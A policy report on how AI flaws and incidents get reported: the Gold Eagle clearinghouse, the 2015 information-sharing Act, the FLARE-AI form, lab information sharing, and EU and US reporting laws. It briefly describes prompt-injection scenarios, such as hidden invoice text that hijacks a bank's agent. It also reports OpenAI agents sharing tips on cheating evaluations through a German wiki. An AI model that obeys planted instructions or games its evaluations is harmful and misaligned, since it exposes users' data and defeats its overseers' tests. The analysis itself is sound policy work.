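Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that people find with AI. President Trump ordered its creation on June 2, 2026, and the White House (2026) announced its launch on July 14. The Treasury leads it, with CISA and the Department of War. According to Gold, in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, a White House official said the aim was to stop teams from duplicating work on the same vulnerabilities and to confirm that reported ones were real. The White House declined to name the companies involved.

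*CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) summarises the process CISA described in August. For example, a bank's AI scanner might find a vulnerability in an open-source library that thousands of firms use. Gold Eagle would take in the report, check whether the vulnerability is real and look for duplicates. If the report met CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure, Gold Eagle would start a case in VINCE, a web platform where the finder, the software's maker and a coordinator can discuss a fix. The coordinator could then publish an advisory. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* gives the opposite order, with VINCE before Gold Eagle, but CISA's own account is presumably more reliable.

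Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center had run VINCE since 2020, with CISA's sponsorship. On September 17, CISA launched a replacement, VINCE-NT, which it hosts and manages itself, as French (2026) reported in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. Since November 17, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has had to use VINCE-NT, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*.

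Gold Eagle leaves most existing arrangements in place. Software makers keep their own disclosure programmes, and people who find vulnerabilities in the traditional way still report them through CISA's disclosure platform. A company under attack should use the usual incident channels, according to a legal alert on Mondaq. Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix anything.

Gold Eagle was not open to the public in August, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative*. A small organisation may have to rely on an intermediary. WaterISAC takes part and will pass relevant findings to water utilities, which can also apply to join directly, according to its *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*.

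### Whether it will help

Duplicate discoveries are a problem. According to Legal 500's *PHP2Shell* (2026), three teams using AI independently found the same two critical flaws in PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites, between August and September 2026. Attackers were exploiting them by October 17, four days before the fixes came out. If all three teams had reported to one place, someone there could have seen that the flaws were easy to find and that the patch was urgent.

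But a clearinghouse can only compare the reports it gets. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that coordinating scans "only works on the people inside the tent". Researchers who don't take part will keep scanning what they like and writing directly to the software's maintainers. She thought Gold Eagle might be better at stopping government agencies from duplicating one another's scans.

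Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the security firm Chainguard, doubted that anyone still needed much help checking reports, because users of models like Mythos had become better at separating real flaws from invented ones. Daniel Stenberg later found at curl that more than half of the Anthropic reports he analysed were not vulnerabilities, which suggests that such help is still needed.

Moussouris warned that the CERT Coordination Center had too few analysts to check the reports, which might wait for weeks or months. Its parent institute replied that automation and AI would analyse and prioritise them first. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, Jay Gazlay, a CISA official, said on October 28 that Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, with an AI front end to sort them. If 200,000 reports arrived in a year and a person spent an hour on each, CISA would need about 110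 full-time analysts. If an AI correctly set aside nine in ten, CISA would need about 11, but a person might never see a serious flaw that the AI set aside by mistake.

Gazlay's figure describes what CISA is planning for. CISA does not appear to have published how many reports Gold Eagle has received since August, how many were duplicates or how many led to patches. Moussouris had asked the government to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped".

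Critics also questioned the choice of the Treasury. The choice is partly explained by large banks being among the first users of Mythos, but Moussouris said software makers and researchers had spent decades building trust with CERT and CISA. Alex Stamos, who later reviewed Cathedral's findings about Anthropic, wanted the government to restaff CISA instead of creating something new. CISA answered that it was helping to run Gold Eagle and that the system would supplement private efforts. Three such efforts had started within a few months of the launch, including one from Lorenc's company. Since September, CISA has also run the platform that handles the resulting cases, which somewhat weakens the objection to the Treasury.

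Moussouris's warning about security still applies. A central list of unpatched vulnerabilities is a more attractive target for attackers than any single company's list, and moving it from a university to a government agency does not change that.

Critics were most positive about Gold Eagle's potential to tell organisations which patches matter and what to do if they can't install one. This could help a rural hospital, for example. But Luta Security argues that no central body can set one order of patching that is always right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. The hospital knows which machine is keeping a patient alive and can't be switched off to install a patch.

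### What the 2015 Act protects

Companies report to Gold Eagle voluntarily, so their lawyers want to know what could happen if they do. That depends largely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with the government and with one another.

In the earlier example, a bank's agent emails account details to a stranger because of text hidden in an invoice. If the bank warns other banks in the way the Act requires, nobody can successfully sue it for sharing the warning. Customers can still sue over the leak itself, because the Act does not change the bank's responsibility for its own security.

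Giving the information to the federal government does not waive the bank's legal privileges, such as the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice. Journalists and competitors can't obtain the information through a freedom of information request. Regulators generally can't use it to take action against the bank's lawful activities, although they may use it to inform general rules on cybersecurity. A bank examiner who finds evidence of the same attack in the bank's own logs can still act on it.

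To get these protections, the bank must share the information for a cybersecurity purpose and first remove any personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat. Reports to the government generally have to go through a designated federal process to get the liability protection. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warned in July that companies should not assume that a report through a university's platform counted as sharing with the government. CISA's move to its own platform probably reduces this risk, but a report through that platform may not count as using the designated process. K&L Gates also suggests considering Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, a separate federal programme that protects reports the government has validated.

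The 2015 Act covers sharing with any private company, including the labs that section 314(b), the anti-money-laundering provision, leaves out. The bank could therefore send the lab the invoice text, the stranger's email address and the model version, with the same protection it has when it warns another bank.

The Act gives much less protection to a person who broke into a system to find a vulnerability. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer crime law. This policy does not bind states or stop a company from suing, and any administration can change it.

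### Which AI failures count

The Act defines a cyber threat indicator as information needed to describe or identify something on a list. The list includes:

- a security vulnerability, or a way to exploit one
- a way to defeat a security control
- a way to trick a legitimate user into helping with either
- the harm caused by an incident

CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* defines a security vulnerability as "any attribute of hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help someone defeat a security control. A security control is a safeguard against unauthorised efforts to damage, disrupt or get into a computer system or its data.

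The hijacked banking agent fits well. The bank's controls were supposed to keep account details from strangers, and an outsider got past them with a hidden instruction. An opposing lawyer might argue that the agent followed instructions, as it was built to do, and that there was no control to defeat. A bank could strengthen its position by setting a separate rule about where the agent may send account data and describing in its report how the attack got round it. The cloned voices that fooled another bank's phone system would probably qualify too, since a voice check is plainly a security control.

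The Act does not cover reports of wrong dosing advice given in reply to an honest question. If a doctor asks about a dose and the model recommends ten times too much, nobody has made an unauthorised effort. The answer may injure a patient, but the Act's reference to harm covers harm from cybersecurity incidents. The Act would probably cover a report of an attack in which someone hid text in a referral letter to switch off the assistant's allergy check, even though the patient might get the same drug.

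Biased grading fits the definition even less. A model that gives lower marks to pupils who speak another language at home does not defeat a security control, so a school that reports the bias gets no protection from the 2015 Act, even if the bias is unlawful.

| Report | Covered by the 2015 Act? | Other law that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text hijacks a bank's agent | Probably | Financial privacy law and the secrecy of suspicious activity reports |
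| Model recommends a tenfold overdose | No, unless an attacker caused it | HIPAA, patient safety and medical device law, malpractice law |
| Model marks some pupils too low | No, unless an attacker caused it | FERPA, civil rights law, state privacy and open-records laws |

The laws in the last column mostly either restrict what an organisation may share or define its responsibilities to patients, pupils and customers. The main exception is the privilege in the patient safety law, which does not cover a report that a hospital sends directly to a lab. A parent or journalist may also be able to obtain a public school district's written report on the grader through the state's open-records law. Contracts can restrict all three organisations further.

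Gold Eagle would be a poor place to send the dosing and grading reports anyway. It coordinates fixes for software vulnerabilities, and analysts who do that work are unlikely to know what dose of methotrexate is safe.

### When competitors compare notes

Banks compete with one another, and so do some hospitals and all the frontier labs. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The 2015 Act makes an exception for private companies that exchange cyber threat indicators or help one another deal with cyber threats. It expressly does not permit them to fix prices, divide up a market or organise a boycott.

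Ordinary antitrust law applies to the dosing and grading reports. It doesn't ban competitors from exchanging information, but courts usually weigh the likely effect on competition, and they worry most about exchanges of current prices, wages and future business plans. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a 2014 statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, partly because the information was technical. The statement did not cover medical errors, but much the same reasoning applies to the pharmacist's report on the missed penicillin allergy.

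The danger comes from what else the hospitals discuss at the meeting. If our twenty hospitals also compare the discounts they get from the assistant's seller, they are exchanging prices. If they agree not to buy it again until the seller fixes the allergy problem, they may have organised a boycott. Each hospital can safely make that decision on its own after reading the same report. It would help to send the findings to an independent body that pools the counts, removes names and keeps prices out of the discussion.

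OpenAI and Anthropic would run little antitrust risk by telling each other about a flaw in both their models, as long as they left out their commercial plans. An agreement to delay new products until both had fixed the flaw would be much riskier because it would limit competition directly, and a safety motive might not make it lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was lawful because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Each lab could still decide on its own to wait, or a regulator with the authority could require a delay.

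### ANCHOR-CI

Some sharing happens in conversation, before anyone writes a report. From 2006, companies and federal agencies met through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Its meetings were exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires groups that advise the government to open their meetings and records to the public. A bank could therefore describe a weakness to officials and other companies in private.

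The Department of Homeland Security ended CIPAC in 2025, and a new government-industry council, ANCHOR-CI, replaces it. While CISA was developing the replacement, Andersen told Cybersecurity Dive that CIPAC's founders had never given it an explicit focus on cybersecurity. He said the new framework would let CISA bring together groups on particular subjects, such as undersea cables, and include companies that had no clear place in the old one. That could make room for AI labs, which supply many critical sectors but don't fit neatly into any of them.

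Critics complain that ANCHOR-CI lacks its predecessor's legal protection. This matters most for conversations that the 2015 Act doesn't cover. The Act might protect a bank's technical description of the invoice attack, if the bank met its conditions. It would not protect a frank discussion of which suppliers respond slowly, or a hospital's account of wrong doses. Federal agencies can close some advisory meetings to the public even without a general exemption, but they must justify it, and a cautious lawyer may tell a client to listen and say nothing.

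### The December 11 deadline

Congress set the 2015 Act to expire after ten years, and it first lapsed on September 30, 2025, for about six weeks during that autumn's government shutdown. It lapsed again briefly in early 2026, before Congress extended it to September 30, 2026. A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to December 11, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

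Industry groups have asked for a longer extension. In a July letter quoted by Federal News Network, several associations told House leaders that Gold Eagle depended on the Act's protections and would be "fundamentally at risk" without them. The associations wanted the extension, so they had reason to describe the danger strongly. After a lapse, Gold Eagle could still receive reports, and information companies had already shared would stay protected. But a company with a new vulnerability to report would have to rely on contracts or other laws, and might reasonably wait.

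Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, has held up a long-term renewal because he wants it to address his concerns about free speech. The House put a renewal through 2035 into section 1706 of its annual defence bill. According to MeriTalk, this section would also define AI, update the government's procedures for sharing information and require the government to keep the ability to share indicators in real time. MeriTalk's description does not suggest that the section would extend the Act to wrong doses or biased marks. Thirty-five business associations urged negotiators on November 1 to keep the section in the final bill.

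A July vote to open debate on the Senate's own version had fallen short, 50 to 46. On December 3 Majority Leader John Thune took the first step towards passing a combined package that would fund the government and might include the defence bill. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, reported that the text might come out that weekend and that votes were likely the following week. Democrats were still pressing for limits on spending for the war with Iran.

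As of December 4, Congress had not passed the ten-year renewal. Government funding also runs out on December 11, and negotiators were discussing another stopgap until late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*. If the defence bill stalls, Congress could attach another short extension of the Act to that stopgap, as it did in September. A bank that found a hijacked agent in the first week of December would have good reason to send its warning before the 11th.

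## Sending one flaw report to many recipients: FLARE-AI

In July 2026 a group of researchers released FLARE-AI, an open-source website that turns one report of a flaw in an AI model into a file many organisations can use. A hospital that finds such a flaw has nowhere to send it comparable to Gold Eagle, which coordinates repairs to ordinary software, and may have to write to several labs, each with its own form.

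### A flaw that several models share

Dozens of products may run on one model, so a weakness in that model can turn up in all of them. Models from different labs can also have the same weakness. Jailbreaks are the clearest example, since text that gets past one lab's safeguards often gets past another's.

The person who finds such a flaw has usually been using only one product. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at a Carnegie Mellon institute and advised the FLARE-AI team, says in *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* (Carnegie Mellon University) that people who report flaws don't check whether other companies' systems share the problem. They often tell only one company. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a flaw might concern a dozen organisations and that filling in all their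 forms could take a day or more.

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) called on labs to invest in shared reporting systems. Both later worked on FLARE-AI.

### Twelve ways to report

Before building the site, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 of the best-known reporting systems. Four belong to labs (two to OpenAI, one each to Anthropic and Google) and accept reports only about that lab's products. The other eight cover any company's AI and include forms from cybersecurity bodies and public incident databases. Three of the 12 let people report anonymously, nine can make reports public, and eight have a process for coordinating with other organisations. The shortest form has 7 fields and the longest, from the nonprofit MITRE, has 53.

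These counts cover what the forms and policies offer, not what happens to reports. The researchers looked up most of the forms in the summer of 2025, so some have probably changed. The OECD's entry is a framework that some governments use internally, not a public form.

The survey and the team's interviews revealed five problems. The most basic is that people can't find the forms. Many of the AI researchers interviewed didn't know how to report a flaw to OpenAI or Anthropic, and even fewer knew of the bodies that coordinate software repairs. Users outside the field, such as a hospital pharmacist, presumably wouldn't know either.

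Someone who does find a form may not be able to tell whether it covers the problem. Google, for example, describes four kinds of prompt attack in its rules but accepts only three of them in its reward scheme. The incident databases also categorize harms differently, so nobody can simply add up their counts.

Many forms are either so long that they discourage people from reporting or so short that they leave out facts a lab needs. To reproduce a failure in Claude, Anthropic would want to know the version, the mode, and whether the user reached the model through the website, the API or another company's product. But most forms identify the model only by name.

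Recipients also tend not to pass reports on, even though the eight systems with a coordination process include Anthropic's, Google's and one of OpenAI's. Researchers who want to inform everyone have to enter much the same information on each form.

The remaining problem is the legal risk of reporting. A person who documents that an image model produces child sexual abuse material may commit a crime just by keeping or sending the evidence. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database gives reporters guidance on this.

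### Reporting a missing "no"

Suppose a hospital has an AI assistant that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. A doctor says "no history of seizures", the draft reads "history of seizures", and she signs it without noticing. Because of the note, a colleague avoids prescribing bupropion, an antidepressant that can provoke seizures, and the patient spends six weeks on another drug that doesn't help. The hospital searches its notes and finds four more that are missing a "no".

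FLARE-AI takes the reporter through eight steps. It starts with three yes-or-no questions. The two about harm and bad intent classify the report, and the third asks about child sexual abuse material. If the reporter answers yes to the third, the form blocks the report and directs them to the proper authorities. The hospital answers yes to the question about harm and no to the other two, so its case is a real-world incident and the form skips the questions about attackers.

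The hospital then fills in its contact details, which are optional, and the affected system. If it knows only the name of the product it bought, it can choose "unknown" for the model, though it would be better to ask the seller. It also has to consider that the fault may not lie in the language model, because the speech recognition software could have missed the "no" before the model received the text.

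To check, a clinician can give the model 200 typed consultations with invented patients, each containing one negative finding. If six of the resulting notes leave out the "no", the failure rate is about 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 6%. Speech recognition can't have caused those errors, because the consultations were typed. Running the same consultations through other labs' models would show which of those labs should also get the report. A model with the same 3% failure rate would have only about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 100 of them.

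The reporter then picks a type of harm from a menu, which opens into narrower choices. The form asks separately how severe the harm is for individuals and for society, because some flaws look minor in a single case but serious at scale. A missing "no" could be one of them. The form then asks for a detailed description, with optional questions about evidence, location, plans to publish and how to reproduce the failure.

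Six fields are compulsory, and a reporter can fill in up to about 30. The hospital has to be careful with several of them.

| Field | What it could reveal about the patient | What the hospital can send instead |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Her illness, drugs and history | An invented consultation with the same error |
| Date of the event | A date connected with her care | The year, or nothing |
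| Session identifier | The stored consultation, if the lab looks it up | The identifier of a test session |
| Evidence files | Her voice, the transcript and the note | Files from the tests |
| Location | Her town | The country |
| People affected | Details that neighbours would recognise | "Patients" |

The hospital can't supply the real session identifier, evidence files or exact date without revealing patient information. A business associate agreement might let it send these to the lab that supplies its model, but that agreement wouldn't cover a second lab or an incident database. So a single report for many recipients can contain only what all of them are allowed to see.

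Under the protections Longpre and colleagues describe, developers would get the full technical details, incident databases would get only the public details, and software would scan free text for personal information. These protections don't make it safe to attach a real consultation, and the scan wouldn't cover a recording.

The hospital's description might read:

> When this model drafts a note from a consultation, it sometimes drops the "no" from a negative finding. It did so in 6 of 200 typed consultations with invented patients. In patient care, one such error led a doctor to avoid a suitable drug.

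### Where the report goes

The last step produces a file in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information so other software can use it. For example, a recipient's system can read the model's version from a labeled field instead of searching a paragraph for it. FLARE-AI can also convert reports to formats that some coordinators already use.

The labels are only as accurate as the reporter's answers. The sample report in the FLARE-AI paper describes an attack that extracted part of the internal weights of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage. The method of detection is listed as "testing", but the answer to the question about real-world harm is yes, so software that counts incidents would include this report.

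The site stores nothing by default. The hospital downloads the file and can then choose recipients from a list on which FLARE-AI has already selected the likely ones, including the developer of any model the report names. The site suggests coordinators such as CERT for security vulnerabilities, and incident databases for harm that has already happened. The published descriptions mention no hospitals or patient safety organisations on the list, so the hospital would have to email those itself, and probably the firm that sold the assistant too.

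FLARE-AI stores nothing, which protects reporters and avoids creating another central list of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal. But if twenty hospitals each report a missing "no", nobody at FLARE-AI will see the pattern. Only a recipient that gets several of the reports can connect them.

So far, FLARE-AI delivers reports directly to only some recipients. At the launch, Zhu and colleagues said the site sent reports to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, but did not name them. For the others, it produced only the file and a list of intended recipients. CERT, MITRE, the AI Incident Database, the OECD, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped with the design, and Longpre and colleagues write that several of them have committed to connect their systems.

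Carnegie Mellon University names one link, to VINCE, where CERT's specialists review each report and, if it seems warranted, arrange disclosure to other affected companies. This would help a reporter who has seen the flaw in only one product. The link may have changed since CISA launched VINCE-NT. But CERT coordinates fixes for security vulnerabilities, which probably don't include a missing "no".

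### Who tested it

Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers. The rest came from organisations such as incident databases, safety groups, bug bounty platforms and policy bodies, and none of the 49 came from a hospital, bank or school.

This may explain why the paper describes detailed rules for illegal images but no comparable guidance on patient records. It may also be why the team leaves supply-chain flaws to future work. Such flaws are the usual case for a hospital that buys its assistant from a firm that rents a model from a lab.

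Security researchers among the 49 used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found. They ran into unclear terms, questions with no "unknown" option, and file uploads with no room to explain the file. The team fixed these problems. Longpre and colleagues don't say how many people took part in these tests, how long a report took, or how the form compared with existing ones. Such tests can help make a form less annoying to use, but they can't show whether labs fix the flaws reported through it.

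The team also leaves that question to future research. It does not appear to have published how many people have used FLARE-AI since its launch, how many reports reached a lab or how many led to a fix.

### Too many reports

An easier form may bring in more weak reports. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence PBC, says in Knight's *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (2026) that FLARE-AI could be useful, but that such schemes often struggle with a flood of reports, many of them not serious. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members include the largest American labs, similarly warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that vague, open-ended mandates burden participants with "low-value noise".

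Sending each report to many places multiplies the work. If people filed 1,000 reports in a year and 12 organisations each spent 15 minutes on every one, the total would be 3,000 hours. If one coordinator read everything first at the same pace and forwarded one report in ten, the total would fall to 550 hours. But the coordinator would have to know which reports mattered, and someone good at judging software attacks might well discard the report about the missing "no".

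Longpre and colleagues deliberately accept reports of all kinds of flaws, because a narrower form would exclude some important ones. They rely on the form's opening questions and labelled fields to help recipients sort the reports. A lab could, for instance, look first at cases that have already caused harm. The questions and fields should also make weak reports quicker to reject, but they don't prevent people from sending them.

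During the consultation, security researchers worried that near-identical reports could flood the system, and suggested software that recognises reports with similar meanings. The paper's summary of the main design changes doesn't include that feature. Because the site stores no reports, it can't compare new ones with earlier ones, so each recipient would probably have to find similar reports itself. Recipients should also count the reports they merge, so that the pattern of repeated reports isn't lost.

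Statistics are optional in FLARE-AI reports. By contrast, participants in a 2024 event at the DEF CON hacking conference had to submit statistically valid reports, and an independent panel settled disputes. Requiring statistics in FLARE-AI would keep out many weak reports, but it would also exclude a doctor who has seen one alarming note and has no time to run 200 tests.

Chowdhury was also concerned that reporting schemes need credible organisations behind them. In June 2026 Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced a bill that might help by having the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, run a voluntary reporting programme. Members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill. The Office of Rep. Deborah Ross describes the programme as a way for AI developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models, which would leave out the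 hospital. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* is broader and refers to voluntary reporting of AI flaws in general.

### What the labs tell one another

The labs already have a private channel for sharing safety information with one another, which the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to in March 2025. By May 2026 six companies were taking part: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share information about weaknesses in models (such as jailbreaks), threats (such as attempts to break into or tamper with a model) and dangerous capabilities (such as help with making biological weapons). They may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve safeguards or design tests.

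According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the sharing is meant for key risks to national security and public safety. The hospital's problem would almost certainly not qualify, even though the definition of a weakness looks broad enough to include the missing "no", since it covers flaws that may compromise a model's "intended functionality". The forum defends the narrow scope, saying it brings together the teams who work on those key risks and gives them information they can use.

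A hospital can't join the Frontier Model Forum. The forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026, announced plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. Some members, such as Amazon and Microsoft, also build products on AI models, so they see what deployers see. Everyone else can only tell a member and hope that it passes the report on. This is a pity, because the forum recommends voluntary channels for near misses, and deployers are often the ones who see them.

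The forum's members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, among other things. The survey found that labs seldom share reports with competitors, but it compared reporting forms and could easily have missed confidential exchanges. The forum says the sharing has led to concrete improvements at member companies. It doesn't identify a flaw that one lab fixed after a warning from another, so outsiders have little evidence for judging that claim.

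The labs have also used the forum to protect their business. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies share information about Chinese competitors that train cheaper models on the answers of American ones. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part. The copying is partly a safety problem, because the imitations may lack the original's safeguards, but US officials also estimate that it costs American labs billions of dollars a year in profit. Rival labs can evidently share warnings about a problem that costs them all money, but they don't lose billions when a model fails to refuse a request it should refuse.

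### Public databases

Anyone can search the AI Incident Database or submit a case to it, and by September 2026 its incident numbers had reached 1,697. Like the OECD's monitor, it draws mainly on news reports, so it probably misses errors that a hospital deals with quietly. Many entries have little to do with flaws in a model. Incident 1697, for example, concerns a former California police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing.

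AVID, another public database, would suit the hospital better because it takes cases directly from users and accepts hazards as well as vulnerabilities. Other hospitals could read the report before buying a similar assistant. Journalists and patients' lawyers could read it too, which is another reason to describe an invented patient. A lab might also read it but has no obligation to.

A newer proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), would keep reports confidential. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 120 members, asked for comments on it on August 4, 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that organisations would send the alliance details of AI security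 incidents, misbehaviour by agents and near misses to analyse. SAFE would suit a bank whose agent nearly emailed account details to a stranger, but it might not suit the hospital, because the proposal is mainly about security.

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that SAFE has no formal safe harbour for companies that volunteer damaging details. The alliance is relying on the security industry's habit of sharing warnings. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, said there had been "very little pushback", but Nvidia helped draft the proposal, and a hospital's lawyers might be harder to persuade.

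## Legal duties to report AI incidents

SAFE would rely on companies to report voluntarily what went wrong, whereas the European Union and three American states have made some reports compulsory. These laws are fairly detailed about what companies must tell regulators, but much less so about what a hospital must tell a lab, or what a lab must tell the people its model has affected.

### A missed heart attack under the EU AI Act

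The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because the Act lists their use, such as credit scoring or the triage of emergency patients. Others are part of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. The main duties fall on the provider, the company that markets the system under its own name. The provider of a triage tool is usually the firm that built it, not the lab whose model it runs on. A hospital that builds and uses its own tool is both provider and deployer.

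Suppose a woman comes to an emergency department in Lyon with nausea and an aching jaw. The triage tool, which a software firm built on a lab's model, ranks her as non-urgent. She is having a heart attack, but she waits four hours and suffers lasting damage.

Article 26 requires the hospital to monitor the tool. If the hospital identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the software firm first, then any importer or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules. Article 72 requires the firm to collect and analyse data on how the tool performs after sale, including data from hospitals.

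artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* reproduces the firm's own duty to report serious incidents to the authority. It must report as soon as it establishes a causal link with the tool, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or the hospital learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The firm can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it may not change the tool in a way that could obscure the cause before it has informed the authority.

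These articles do not require anyone to report incidents to the lab. Under the Act, labs must give technical information to firms that build on their models, but those firms are not required to report failures to the lab.

| Step | What the Act requires | How the information can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Staff connect the delay with the tool | Trained people must oversee the tool | Everyone blames a busy night |
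| The hospital tells the firm and the authority | Immediately | The hospital decides that the nurse caused the delay |
| The firm reports to the authority | Within 15 days | The firm finds no likely causal link |
| The authority tells the European Commission | Immediately | The report doesn't identify the underlying model |
| The firm tells the lab | Nothing | The firm rewrites its prompt and moves on |

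If staff recognise a share $r$ of such incidents, hospitals pass on a share $h$ of those, and firms pass a share $f$ of what they hear to the lab, the lab learns of

$$r \times h \times f.$$

With invented values of 30%, 80% and 25%, the result is 6%. A legal duty to report does little about failures nobody notices, so even if every hospital fully complied, the figure would rise only to 7.5%, whereas it would rise to 12% if staff recognised twice as many incidents.

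Many triage tools are also medical devices. Separate device-reporting rules cover injuries involving these tools, and the AI Act requires a report only when the incident breaches laws that protect fundamental rights.

The reporting chain is shorter when one company makes both the model and the system. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, such a company generally reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI models. The Office must then inform the authority in the country where the company or its representative is based, which may not be the country where the patient was hurt. This does not apply to AI in regulated products, so a lab that sold a triage tool as a medical device would still deal with national authorities.

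### The new dates

The 2026 amendment also postponed many of the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These rules now apply to systems on the list of uses from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. The postponement includes the hospital's duty under Article 26.

The position of Articles 72 and 73 is less clear, because they sit in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* treats both as applying to AI in regulated products since August 2, 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the amendment, gives only the later dates for high-risk obligations. The later dates seem more natural to me as a reading of the law's purpose,

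 since the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk are themselves among those postponed. If Digital Policy Alert is right, makers of these products already have to report serious incidents, while deployers have no duty to tell them about any until 2028.

A firm that puts a triage tool on the market before the relevant date can keep selling identical copies afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Tools intended for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030. Replacing the underlying model might well count as a significant change, which would give a cautious firm a reason to keep the old model.

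The European Commission (2025) has issued draft guidance on Article 73 but does not appear to have published a final version. The draft does not cover the separate duty on labs.

### What labs must report in Europe

That duty is in Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. It has applied since August 2025, and the amendment did not delay it. Labs must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible remedies, to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

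The exact deadlines come from the EU's Code of Practice, which labs can sign to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a serious cybersecurity breach within 5, a death within 10, and other serious harm to health, property or rights within 15. Each deadline is counted from when the lab learns that its model was involved, which might never happen in the case of the woman in Lyon.

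Signatories of the Code agree to look for incidents in news reports, research and incident databases, and to tell the firms and users who depend on their models how to report one. The software firm still doesn't have to report incidents to the lab.

OpenAI's agents provided an early test of Article 55 in 2026. For about two months they used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, to swap tips on cheating in OpenAI's evaluations. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). In September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when it arrived (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported promptly or waited until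 journalists had the story.

Representative Pat Ryan said OpenAI refused to answer when he and Representative Greg Casar asked whether it knew of other cases like its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The Commission got a report on an incident that OpenAI had apparently not disclosed to members of Congress. This is some evidence that mandatory reporting works, though the public learned of the incident from the press.

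### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report an incident. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

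A similar law in Illinois also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the first such requirement in any state. An auditor might find an incident that a lab had wrongly decided not to report.

None of the three laws requires a hospital, bank or school to report anything. California must provide a way for members of the public to report critical safety incidents, so a hospital could use it, but few of the failures a hospital sees would qualify. California's definition covers:

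- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

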